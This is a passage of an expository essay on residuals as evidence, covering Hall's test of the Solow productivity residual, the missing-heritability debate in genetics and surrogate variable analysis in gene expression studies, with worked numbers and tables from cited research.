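In the late 1980s the economist Robert Hall proposed a test of whether the residual measures technical change. If it does, it should not respond to changes in demand unrelated to technology. A military build-up, for example, increases orders for trucks and uniforms but does not immediately give anyone a better way to make them.

Hall tested whether the residual moved with military spending, the world oil price and the party of the US president, which he used because they change output for reasons other than better techniques. In many industries it did. Checking whether the residual rises when firms use more labour and capital would not have been enough, because better techniques might cause firms to expand. Military spending also pays for research, but research usually takes years to raise productivity, so it is a poor explanation for an immediate response in the residual.

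At least three departures from Solow's assumptions could produce this result:

- **Market power.** If firms charge more than the cost of producing one more unit, wages understate what an extra hour adds to output. With constant returns and a price *μ* times that cost, the residual equals true technical change plus (*μ* − 1)(1 − *s*)(*l* − *k*). If *μ* is 1.2, labour's share is 0.7 and a boom makes hours grow 3 points faster than capital, the residual is 0.42 points too high.
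- **Increasing returns.** If 10% more of every input yields 11% more output, a 4% rise in inputs adds 0.4 points to the residual.
- **Varying use of capacity.** The statistics count the machines a firm owns. If it responds to a boom by running them for 5% longer, and capital's share is 0.3, the residual rises by 1.5 points with no change in technique. Employees who work harder without working longer have a similar effect.

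Hall first emphasised market power. His estimates implied that prices in several broad sectors were at least twice the cost of producing an extra unit, which many economists found hard to believe. In 1990 he repeated the test with weights based on costs instead of revenue, so that market power alone could not make the residual fail the test. It still failed, which he took as evidence of increasing returns.

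Later work gives more support to varying use of capacity. In 1995 Craig Burnside, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo used electricity consumption to measure how intensively factories used their capital. With this measure, they no longer found evidence against constant returns to scale, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the new residual measured technology. Electricity use therefore helped track booms and recessions in manufacturing, although Jorgenson and Griliches had been wrong to extend a long-term trend in it to the whole economy.

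### How large are the corrections?

The size of the correction depends on the period. Denison had already tried to remove the effects of strong and weak demand from his estimates, given here in percentage points a year:

| | 1950–55 | 1955–62 | 1950–62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual as measured | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Adjusted for demand | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.41 |

The adjustment hardly matters over the whole period, because booms and recessions largely cancel out. But without it, productivity growth seems to halve in the middle of the decade. The adjustment removes about three-quarters of that apparent slowdown.

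The short-run corrections matter most to economists who study recessions. In the 1980s Edward Prescott and others used the Solow residual to measure changes in technology and concluded that these changes caused more than half of the fluctuations in the post-war US economy. In their models, better technology makes people work more, and the raw residual does rise in booms.

Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball corrected the residual for market power, returns to scale and capacity use. They used hours per worker to track capacity use, reasoning that a firm that needs more from its staff and machines will also lengthen the working week. *Is the technology driven real business cycle hypothesis dead* (Francis and Ramey, 2005) reports that with this method, hours worked fall when technology improves. Two other papers reached the same result by different methods, one using data on patents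 and research spending.

The patent data are a useful independent check, but economists still dispute the fall in hours. The third paper identified technology by its permanent effect on productivity. Lawrence Christiano, Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson found that its result reverses if the statistical model uses the level of hours instead of their growth. Hall's test gives good reason to doubt that the raw residual measures technology, regardless of how this dispute is resolved.

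### Intangible capital

Firms also invest in intangible assets such as software, designs, staff training and better ways of organising work. National accountants long treated most of this spending as a running cost, like electricity, so it counted neither as output nor as capital. The United States began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, but it still leaves out most spending on training and organisation.

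The omission can bias the residual in either direction. Suppose recorded output rises from 100 to 102 while unrecorded investment rises from 10 to 12. Total output has grown by 3.6%, but the accounts show 2%, so at first the residual is likely to be too low. Later, the new software and training help produce recorded output. The accounts then include that output but not the capital that helped produce it, so the residual is likely to be too high.

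In 2009 Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel estimated that US statistics for 2003 left out about $800 billion of intangible investment. When they included it, output per worker grew faster, capital became the main source of that growth and the residual's contribution shrank. But in 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment that accompanies computers and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above its official level. The estimates differ partly because the second covers investment that was still growing quickly.

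This uncertainty makes recent productivity figures hard to interpret. Official US productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s, recovered from the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Some of the later slowdown could reflect investment that the accounts miss, but useful innovations could also have become rarer, and economists cannot distinguish these explanations using the residual alone.

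### One name for many causes

The mistake was to name the residual after one presumed cause. Denison listed seven reasons why output per unit of input might rise. Advances in knowledge were only one, and the others included larger markets, workers moving to jobs where they produce more, and better roads and courts. Charles Hulten's history of the measure, *Total Factor Productivity*, adds that critics fault the output figures for omitting such things as environmental damage from growth and improvements in product quality.

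The name is also misleading because the residual misses some technical change. If a new machine does twice as much work and statisticians record it as twice as much capital, the improvement counts as capital growth. Feder (2025) argues that standard productivity measures also miss part of the effect of innovations that change how much capital or labour contributes to output. For example, an innovation that makes machines more useful relative to workers can raise both the residual and capital's weight in the calculation.

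Geneticists took a similar risk when they called a gap in their results "missing heritability". Abramovitz's phrase was safer because it did not suggest a cause. Jorgenson and Griliches saw the problem with calling the residual technical progress, but they made a similar mistake by presuming it was measurement error. They used evidence from factory motors to correct for machine hours, which removed more than half a percentage point of annual growth from the residual, as they expected.

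## Missing heritability in human genetics

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in people's height. The variants that researchers had linked to height by 2008 accounted for only about 5%. Geneticists called the difference "missing heritability", and many expected to find it in variants they had not yet identified. They have since found a good deal of it there, but some of it may never have existed, because the estimates from twins and other relatives may have been too high.

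### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that comes from genetic differences between people. It does not describe how much of one person's height is due to genes. It also depends on the population and the measurement. If everyone had the same diet, the heritability of height would rise, because differences in diet would no longer add to the variation. Random measurement errors would lower it by adding variation that isn't genetic.

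Most of the debate is about narrow-sense heritability, which counts only additive effects. People carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, and its effect is additive if each copy changes the trait by the same amount. A variant with frequency *p* that adds *a* per copy contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the trait's variance. Height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so its variance is about 49 cm². A variant that adds 3 mm per copy contributes 0.09% of that variance if its frequency is 50%, but 250 times less if its frequency is 0.1%.

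Broad-sense heritability also counts non-additive effects. These include dominance, where the second copy of a variant changes the trait by a different amount from the first, and interactions between variants.

### Estimates from twins, other relatives and strangers

Identical twins share all their genetic variants, while fraternal twins share half on average. Hussain (2025), in *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies*, works through the geneticist Douglas Falconer's formula for estimating heritability from this difference. The formula subtracts the fraternal twins' correlation for a trait from the identical twins' correlation and doubles the result. If the identical twins' correlation is 0.80 and the fraternal twins' is 0.50, the estimated heritability is 0.60, and researchers attribute the other 0.20 of the identical twins' correlation to their shared environment.

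This removes the effect of upbringing only if both kinds of twins have equally similar environments. The formula also assumes that genetic effects are additive. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance but only a quarter of the dominance variance, so the formula gives the additive share plus one and a half times the dominance share. If the true additive share is 0.40 and the dominance share is 0.20, the correlations are 0.60 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The formula then gives 0.70, which exceeds both the narrow-sense heritability (0.40) and the broad-sense heritability (0.60). Hussain argues that more elaborate twin models have the same weakness, because two correlations are not enough to separate additive from dominance effects.

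Researchers can also estimate heritability from other relatives. Full siblings share half of their variants and first cousins share an eighth, so additive effects should make siblings four times as correlated as cousins. But siblings usually grow up in the same home and cousins in different homes, so more distant relatives also have less similar environments.

The newest estimates use measured DNA and do not need relatives. Some pairs of strangers happen to share slightly more DNA than others. If those pairs are also slightly more alike in height, researchers can calculate how much of the variation in height the measured variants explain. The usual version of this method, GREML, misses any variant that is neither measured nor usually inherited along with a measured one. It also assumes that people with similar DNA do not have similar environments for some other reason, such as coming from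 the same region.

### A gap between two estimates

Missing heritability is the heritability estimated from relatives minus the heritability estimated from DNA. Nobody observes heritability, so both estimates come from models, whereas the residuals of Uranus or a pulsar compare an observation with a calculation.

A geneticist can predict one person's height from known variants and subtract the prediction from the real height to get a residual. But that residual mixes the effects of undiscovered variants with those of diet, illness and chance, and nobody can tell how much of it is genetic. Researchers therefore have no individual values of missing heritability to plot or search for patterns. If the heritability estimate from DNA is 20 percentage points below the estimate from relatives, the first could be 20 points too low, the second could be 20 points too high, or the gap could be some combination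 of the two.

### From 5% to 45% of the variation in height

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of common variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three such studies of height included more than 50,000 samples and found 54 locations in the genome that explained about 5% of the variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes later work with more than 180,000 people that found 180 locations, which explained just over 10%. No single variant explained more than 0.11%.

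Because they run so many tests, researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false positives, usually a p-value below 5 in 100 million. A study needs about 32,000 people to have an even chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.09% of the variation, and about 320,000 for one that explains a tenth as much. Thousands of real effects could therefore go undetected.

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, avoided the significance threshold by fitting all the variants at once. They used 294,831 SNPs (places where a single letter of DNA varies) in 3,925 people, none more closely related than distant cousins. Without trying to identify which variants were responsible, they estimated that all of them together explained 45% of the variation in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. About 40 percentage points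 of the missing heritability had already been in the data, spread over effects too small to detect one by one.

That left a gap of 35 points between 45% and the 80% estimated from relatives. Yang and colleagues suspected that the measured variants were imperfect markers for the ones that affect height. Markers work because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, but common markers predict nearby rare variants poorly. To estimate the effect of this, they used some of the measured variants as stand-ins for the unknown causes and checked how well the others predicted them. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 54%. Using only stand-ins with a frequency below 10% raised it to 84%, with a standard error of 16 points. Rarer variants could therefore explain the remaining gap, but the analysis did not establish that they do.

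Geneticists later named the two parts of missing heritability. "Hiding" heritability is the difference between what the individually identified variants explain and what all the measured variants explain together. "Still-missing" heritability is the difference between what all the measured variants explain and the heritability estimated from relatives.

If Yang and colleagues were right about the hidden heritability, larger studies should eventually identify the variants responsible. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants that together explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. This was a good independent check because the earlier method had estimated the variants' total contribution without identifying any of them. The same variants explain only 10–20% in other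 populations, probably because the markers are less closely correlated with the causal variants there.

### Sequencing whole genomes

Testing the rare-variant explanation required reading whole genomes. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 40 million variants, with frequencies down to 0.01%, in the genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. For comparison, they also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives. Using the same study for both estimates avoids differences in how studies define and measure a trait.

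On average across 34 traits, the sequence data captured 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants, meaning those with a frequency of at least 1%, contributed 68 points and rare ones 20. Here are some of the results:

| Trait | From relatives | From sequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 0.80 |
| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 1.02 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.392 | 0.339 | 0.86 |
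| Educational attainment | 0.409 | 0.347 | 0.85 |
| Fluid intelligence score | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.81 |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.49 |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 0.34 |

The difference was not statistically significant for 25 traits. For ten of these, the estimate from relatives was too imprecise to be informative. The estimate for coronary heart disease, for example, was 0.300 with a standard error of 0.113. Wainschtein and colleagues therefore emphasise the other 15, whose heritability "may no longer be missing". Fourteen of these are physical measurements such as blood pressure, cholesterol and red blood cell count, and the other is sleep duration.

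The length of telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, has the largest relative gap. One possible reason is that children inherit the caps themselves from their parents, as well as variants that affect how long the caps grow.

For nine traits the ratio was above 1. A true share cannot exceed 1, so these values reflect errors in the two estimates. The 88% is an average of 34 ratios that gives a trait with low heritability as much weight as height. Dividing the average estimate from sequence data by the average estimate from relatives gives 85%.

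Capturing heritability in this way does not identify the individual variants. The common variants that Wainschtein and colleagues identified explained 31% of common-variant heritability on average, and the rare ones explained 11% of rare-variant heritability. Much of the heritability of these traits is therefore still hidden in Yang and colleagues' sense.

### Corrections for geography and for choice of partner

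If people from one part of Britain share some variants and also stay longer at school, those variants will seem to affect education. Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for broad patterns of ancestry and then for birthplace, dividing people into as many as 100 geographic clusters. The geneticist Sasha Gusev reports in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025) that the estimates for educational attainment and the intelligence score began at 48–61%, fell to 40–43% after the correction for ancestry and ended at 32–34% with the finest geographic correction. The estimate for height hardly changed. Gusev notes that nobody knows whether 100 clusters are enough or too many.

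People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which geneticists call assortative mating. When two tall people have children, the children inherit variants for tallness from both sides, so people with one such variant are more likely to have others. This correlation makes some methods overestimate heritability. A simpler alternative to GREML estimated heritability at 0.862 for height and 0.464 for education. After a correction for assortative mating, the estimates fell to 0.702 and 0.353, close to the GREML figures.

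### The remaining 12%

Wainschtein and colleagues think the remaining 12% could come from several sources, including variants with a frequency below 0.01%. Including these variants in a secondary analysis changed most heritability estimates little, but raised the estimate for number of children from 0.074 to 0.126, which no longer differs significantly from the estimate based on relatives. The researchers advise caution because the same analysis gave negative heritabilities for many traits, a sign that the model was wrong.

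Another source of missing heritability is long deletions, duplications and rearrangements of DNA, which standard sequencing often misses. *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability* found that including them raised the heritability estimate by a median of 3.4% across 31 traits. The reference genome that Wainschtein and colleagues used also lacks about 8% of human DNA. The estimate from relatives may still be too high, in which case the true gap is smaller than 12%.

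### What is the 88% a share of?

Heritability estimates from relatives average only about 0.33, and the sequence data explain on average 28% of the variation in a trait. Typical twin studies give much higher heritability figures. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) compared the two sets of estimates and found that those from relatives were about 60% as high as those from twins. Whole genomes capture 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and therefore only about half (53%) of the heritability that twin studies report.

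Part of the reason is how Wainschtein and colleagues modelled the resemblance between relatives. For most traits, they included one term proportional to relatedness and another proportional to its square. Between siblings and first cousins, the first term falls to a quarter of its size and the second to a sixteenth. They counted only the first as narrow-sense heritability. The second captures non-additive effects and any effects of shared environment that shrink quickly as relatives become more distant, so the benchmark already excludes some of what a twin study might count as genetic.

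According to Astral Codex Ten, both sides of the debate said the result supported them. People who think genes explain most differences between people emphasised that the missing variants had been found. Their opponents pointed out that there had been less to find than twin studies suggested. Both observations are correct. The study is good evidence that rare variants account for much of the heritability that common variants left unexplained, but it did not test whether twin estimates are right.

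### Random differences between siblings

Two newer methods avoid most environmental confounding by using random variation in the DNA that parents pass on. Siblings share half of their variants on average, but the share varies with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. *How to estimate heritability* explains that this variation arises at conception and is approximately independent of most environmental effects. Sibling regression, one of the two methods, tests whether pairs who share more DNA are more alike. If a trait's heritability is 0.8, its correlation should be 0.064 higher between siblings who share 54% than between siblings who share 46%.

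Detecting such a small difference takes a very large sample. The standard error for *N* pairs is roughly 1/(0.04 × √*N*), or about 0.18 for 20,000 pairs and 0.035 for 500,000. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* (2021) used almost 20,000 pairs from the UK Biobank, and its standard errors were large for every trait.

Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) needs DNA from both parents as well. It compares people across many families and uses only the part of their genetic similarity that their parents' DNA does not predict. Its developers applied it to 54,888 Icelanders in 2018.

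The methods agree for some traits and not for others. The table combines figures from Wainschtein and colleagues, Hussain, Gusev, the Icelandic study and *Missing Heritability* (2025), an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay:

| Method | Height | BMI | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | about 80% | 65–75% | about 40% |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank | 88% | 39% | 41% |
| Sibling regression | about 75% | 39–55% | 8% |
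| RDR | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Whole-genome sequences | 71% | 34% | 35% |

The education figures from sibling regression and RDR each have a standard error of more than 9 points.

The genetic contribution to height is large by every method, and the sequence data capture most of it. Its exact size is still uncertain, as the low RDR figure, with a standard error of 4.4 points, shows. The other two traits are harder to explain.

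### The case that twin estimates are too high

Gusev averages each method's heritability estimates over all the traits studied and gets about 30% for sibling regression, RDR and whole-genome sequencing, compared with 50–60% for twin studies. He concludes that twin studies overestimate narrow-sense heritability about twofold, and that neither rare variants nor interactions can explain the difference. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer accepts this reading, although he calls the 30% average a "funny mean".

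The averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the three methods covered mostly different traits. Two averages can match by accident if one study included more heritable traits. The sibling regression and RDR estimates for BMI in the table disagree, an exception that Gusev discusses.

There is also direct evidence that shared environments can inflate heritability estimates from relatives. *Mapping the heritability of disease* (Auning, Trabjerg and colleagues, 2026) used Danish health registers, which do not record whether twins are identical, so it compared same-sex twins, about 45% of whom are identical, with opposite-sex twins, who never are. Adding ordinary siblings to the opposite-sex group consistently raised the heritability estimates, from an average of 0.45 to 0.51. Ordinary siblings differ in age, unlike twins, so the comparison that includes them probably counts some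 of the twins' extra shared environment as genetic. Pneumonia was among the diseases with the largest differences, as expected if twins catch infections together.

This does not show how large the bias is in a standard twin study, which compares only twins. But the method is sensitive to small differences between the two correlations, because it multiplies the difference by about 4.4 instead of 2. The multiplier is larger because fewer than half of the same-sex pairs are identical. An environmental effect that raised one correlation by 0.02 would raise the heritability estimate by about 0.09.

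Comparing several kinds of relatives can help separate the causes, much as comparing pulsars does. For instance, dominance should make full siblings more similar but not parents and children, while a shared home can make both pairs more similar. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013) compared six classes of relatives in Iceland for type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The differences between classes were consistent with shared environment alone, but not with dominance alone or interactions between variants alone.

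### Phantom heritability

Yang and colleagues had dismissed non-additive effects as an explanation because narrow-sense heritability excludes them by definition. But non-additive effects can still inflate the estimates from relatives, as the twin formula shows.

Geneticists had concentrated on finding more variants to explain the missing heritability. In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) argued that the estimates of total heritability might instead be too high, and they called the excess "phantom heritability". In their model, a trait depends on several biological pathways, and the weakest one sets the outcome. They calculated that if Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, involved three such pathways, interactions between them could account for 80% of its missing heritability.

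Other geneticists replied that for highly heritable traits the model produces a lot of phantom heritability only if shared environment also matters strongly. Later results suggest that interactions do not explain missing heritability in general, though they may matter for particular traits. Hussain thinks BMI is one of them. Interactions can raise estimates from twins and siblings but should hardly affect estimates from distant relatives or strangers, and the BMI estimates fit that pattern. Twin estimates are still higher than sibling estimates, which Hussain thinks is partly because the twin formula overcounts non-additive effects.

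Gusev suggests a different kind of interaction, between genes and the home. In a reply in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, he notes that twin models count this as narrow-sense heritability. For example, a variant might increase appetite only in homes with plenty of snacks. In such a home, identical twins both have the variant or both lack it, but fraternal twins may differ. The effect therefore makes identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, even though it depends on the home.

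Researchers do not always consider that the heritability estimate they use as a benchmark might be wrong. *Heritability of Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis* (2026), a Swedish twin study, estimated heritability at 0.78 for Crohn's disease and 0.57 for ulcerative colitis. It concluded that the gap between these figures and what known variants explain implies that much of the genetics "remains to be discovered". That may be right, but the gap alone does not imply it, because the twin estimates could be too high.

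### The defence of twin estimates

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams thinks twin estimates are roughly accurate for the circumstances researchers studied, and describes this as the mainstream view. Its defenders can reasonably ask what, other than genes, makes identical twins so much more alike than fraternal twins. Parents may treat identical twins more similarly, but it is hard to see how that would affect white blood cell counts. Yet Astral Codex Ten found that heritability estimates from the UK Biobank fall as far below twin estimates for blood measurements as they do for behavioural traits.

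Two common explanations, assortative mating and differences between regions or social groups, do not explain why twin estimates are higher than estimates from DNA or from a wide range of relatives. Both can inflate the DNA and relative-based estimates, but not the twin estimates. Regional and social differences make identical and fraternal twins more alike by the same amount, so they cancel when researchers subtract one correlation from the other. Assortative mating makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, which lowers the twin estimate.

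The largest sibling study gives some support to both sides. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* (2025) found that shared environment had a significant effect on behaviour and on the risk of diabetes, which may have inflated other estimates. But it found heritabilities of 0.34 for taking up smoking and 0.48 for a question about preferring to talk or listen. The smoking figure is twice the 0.17 that Wainschtein and colleagues obtained from sequence data. The populations and questions differed, but this gap does not fit the view that sequence data account for nearly all heritability.

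For most blood and body measurements, whole-genome data account for most or all of the heritability estimated from non-twin relatives. Twin studies give higher estimates, and neither side of the debate has convincingly explained why.

### Education and intelligence

The case against the older estimates is strongest for education. Parents pass genetic variants to their children, and their own variants also influence the home they provide. A parent's DNA is therefore an omitted variable correlated with the child's DNA, just as family background is correlated with schooling in the pay example.

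Researchers who have the parents' DNA can include it in the regression. In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) did this for Norwegian children's national test scores at age 10. Common variants explained 31% of the variation in scores before they included the parents' DNA and 22% afterwards. Another method put the direct effect of the children's own variants at 17%. For height at age 7, the first method's estimate also fell, from 35% to 22%, but the second method put the direct effect at 32%, ten percentage points higher in the same group of families.

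Sibling regression gives even lower figures for education. Gusev cites an analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs that estimated a heritability of 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, and a Mexican study that estimated −10%, with a standard error of 11 points. *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* warns that the apparent absence of genetic effects could come from sampling error or assortative mating. The model in *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* shows that sibling regression recovers only the genetic variance that would exist if people chose partners at random. People choose partners who resemble them in education more than in most other traits. The direct genetic effect on education is probably well below 40%, but these studies are too imprecise to show how far below.

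The heritability of intelligence is less clear. The UK Biobank used a short test with an estimated reliability of 0.61, meaning that 39% of the variation in scores was measurement noise. Critics of the low heritability estimate of 0.33 divide it by 0.61 and get about 0.55, which is close to many twin estimates. This correction is fair for estimating the heritability of the underlying ability rather than of the test score. However, it raises the estimate from relatives by the same factor, so the gap between the two remains. It also doesn't correct for family background or geography, to which the uncorrected score was unusually sensitive. Astral Codex Ten reports only one known sibling regression study of intelligence, which found a heritability of 75% but with low confidence.

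### Psychiatric disorders

The gaps are widest for psychiatric and related behavioural traits. For behavioural problems, Gusev's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports heritability estimates of 6% from common variants and 58% from twins. Auning and colleagues compared methods within the Danish population and found that common variants explained 11% of the variation in risk of psychiatric disorders, about a quarter of the additive genetic variation they estimated from relatives.

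The sequencing results do not settle this, because the 34 traits included a neuroticism score but no psychiatric disorder. Rare variants could matter more for psychiatric disorders than for blood pressure. People with severe psychiatric illness have fewer children on average, so natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. Auning and colleagues found signs of stronger selection in psychiatric disorders than in neurological ones. But *Is missing heritability actually missing?* calculates that rare variants would dominate only if selection were far stronger than geneticists have estimated for typical variants affecting brain-related traits.

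Whole genomes from many more patients could show how much rare variants contribute to a disease. A general sample like the UK Biobank contains too few people with most diseases to measure this, so Wainschtein and colleagues recommend studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately. Researchers would still need to study families to find out whether the twin estimate of heritability was right.

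## Surrogate variables in gene expression data

Gene expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene. Researchers measure it for thousands of genes in every sample, so they have many residuals to search for patterns, whereas geneticists have no individual values of missing heritability to search. An unrecorded cause, such as the day a laboratory processed the sample or the mixture of cell types in it, often affects many genes at once and leaves a similar pattern in all their residuals. An analyst can estimate the cause from this pattern without knowing what it is.

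*Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis* (Leek and Storey, 2007) introduced the best-known method for doing this, surrogate variable analysis (SVA). Like pulsar timing, SVA relies on agreement between residuals, but the analyst need not know the pattern beforehand.

### How the method works

Suppose a study measures four genes in two healthy and two diseased people. The laboratory processed the first sample from each group on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but nobody recorded the days.

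| Gene | Healthy 1 | Healthy 2 | Diseased 1 | Diseased 2 | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 10 | +2, −2, +2, −2 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 7 | +3, −3, +3, −3 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

The analyst first fits the known variable, disease, to each gene. Here that means subtracting each group's average, which leaves the residuals in the last column. The residuals form a matrix with a row for each gene and a column for each sample.

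The next step is a singular value decomposition. It first finds the pattern across samples that, scaled separately for each gene, accounts for as much of the matrix as possible. It then finds the best pattern uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first pattern here is +1, −1, +1, −1, and the four genes have multiples of 2, 3, −1 and 0. The squared residuals sum to 60, and this pattern accounts for 56 of that, or 93%.

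The decomposition always produces a leading pattern, so the analyst needs to know how large a share of the variation that pattern would explain by chance. Leek and Storey used a permutation test in which they shuffled each gene's residuals among the samples separately, to destroy any agreement between genes, then fitted the known variable again and repeated the decomposition. With only four genes, the shuffled data give a share of 93% or more about 42% of the time, so a share of 93% does not establish a shared cause. With 100 genes of each kind, the largest share in the shuffled data would typically be about 53%, and 93% would be very strong evidence of a shared cause.

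The analyst then picks out the genes that follow the pattern, here genes 1 to 3, and returns to their original expression values. Of the main patterns in those values, the analyst uses the one most similar to the residual pattern as the surrogate variable. The original values are needed because residuals never correlate with a variable already in the regression, so a pattern taken directly from them would leave out any part of the hidden cause that varies with disease.

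Finally, the analyst refits every gene using both disease and the surrogate variable. Disease raises the expression of gene 1 by 2 units, which was hard to detect among residuals of the same size. Including the surrogate variable removes those residuals.

### Leek and Storey's tests

Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. Disease affected 300 of the genes and a hidden factor affected about 300, with some overlap. The permutation test correctly found a single shared pattern in 99.5% of the studies, and the surrogate variable had an average correlation of 0.95 with the hidden factor. The method picked out only 30.5% of the genes the factor affected, along with 9.9% of the unaffected genes, but that was enough to estimate the pattern.

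They repeated the simulation with a hidden factor whose correlation with disease averaged 0.50. The test still found one pattern in 94.5% of studies, and the average correlation between the surrogate variable and the hidden factor was 0.94. But the standard deviation of that correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.22, so a few of the estimates must have been very poor.

Leek and Storey tested the method on real data, using kidney samples from 133 patients to look for genes whose expression changes with age. Some samples came from the outer part of the kidney and some from the inner part, a difference that affects the expression of thousands of genes. They withheld the tissue type from the analysis, and the top surrogate variable correlated with it at 0.86. Ignoring tissue type, they found 422 genes whose expression changes with age. Including the true tissue type raised this to 795, and including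 the surrogate variable instead raised it to somewhat over 500, nearly all of which were among the 795. They considered the two adjusted results very similar, but the surrogate variable recovered only about a third of the genes they had missed by ignoring tissue type.

In a study of 15 breast tumours, adjusting for a hidden factor reduced the number of genes whose expression differed between two genetic types of tumour from 96 to 52. Leek and Storey thought the hidden factor had produced many of the original differences. For one gene, four of the eight tumours of the second type had almost the same expression as tumours of the first type. Their explanation is plausible, but no one knew what the hidden factor was, so they couldn't check it as they had with the kidney data.

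### A hidden factor that varies with disease

The difficult case is a hidden factor that differs between healthy and diseased people. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, work out what the residuals leave undetermined. For each gene,

apparent effect of disease = real effect + *α* × (hidden factor's effect on that gene),

where *α* is the average difference in the hidden factor between diseased and healthy people. This is the omitted-variable bias formula, applied to thousands of outcomes with the same *α*. The residuals show how strongly each gene responds to the hidden factor, but they contain no information about *α*.

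Here are four new genes, with the real effects that two values of *α* would imply:

| Gene | Hidden factor's effect | Apparent effect of disease | Real effect if *α* = 0 | Real effect if *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The residuals are the same whether disease affects all four genes or only D. In the worst case, the laboratory processes every healthy sample on Monday and every diseased one on Tuesday, and the day then has no effect on the residuals.

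SVA deals with this indirectly by returning to the original expression values, which works only if the chosen genes mostly reflect the hidden factor and not disease. Wang and colleagues tested a later version of SVA in simulations where hidden factors explained half of the variance in the variable of interest, compared with about a quarter in Leek and Storey's harder simulation. Both SVA and an analysis that ignored the hidden factors produced far too many false positives.

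### Negative controls and sparse effects

One solution is to use negative controls, genes that the investigator already believes disease does not affect. Any apparent effect of disease on them must come from the hidden factor. If A, B and C are negative controls, the apparent effect of disease on each is half the hidden factor's effect on it, so *α* is 0.5 and the real effect on D is 4. A family of methods called RUV, for "remove unwanted variation", works this way.

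The result depends on choosing the right controls. If the investigator wrongly used D as the only control, *α* would be 7/6, and disease would seem to lower gene A by 2.7 units. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* describes a pragmatic approach in which analysts take candidate controls from earlier studies or from the data and keep those that help remove unwanted variation. This is reasonable when they can measure the unwanted variation separately, but riskier when they judge success by whether the results match the biology they expected.

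Analysts don't have to choose controls if they assume that disease has no real effect on most genes, as a method called LEAPP does. In the table, three of the four genes lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, so LEAPP would treat D as the exception. The assumption that most genes are unaffected is often plausible. For example, Wang and colleagues examined a data set of 31 samples that compared men and women, in which the median gene had a *t*-statistic of −1.8 instead of near zero. Sex is unlikely to shift most genes in the same direction, so a hidden factor is a better explanation. After adjustment, the median was −0.12.

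Comparing the sexes also provides a partial answer key, because most of the genes that really differ should be on the X or Y chromosome or have some relation to it. The table below shows how many of each method's 100 most significant genes were on those chromosomes. Wang and colleagues calculated the figures without adjustment and quote the others from an earlier comparison by Gagnon-Bartsch, Jacob and Speed, who developed RUV-4, a version of RUV:

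| Method | Study with 84 samples | Study with 31 samples |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11 | 20 |
| SVA | 27 | 26 |
| RUV-4 (negative controls) | 28 | 31 |
| LEAPP (sparse effects) | 26 | 27 |

All three methods improved the ranking, and SVA did about as well as the others. Its failure in the simulations therefore suggests that it is unreliable under strong confounding, not that it usually fails. With only 30 controls among the 5,000 simulated genes, RUV-4 estimated *α* imprecisely, and it reported too many false positives because it did not account for this imprecision. A version that did account for it had the right error rate but missed more of the real effects.

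### Removing real biology

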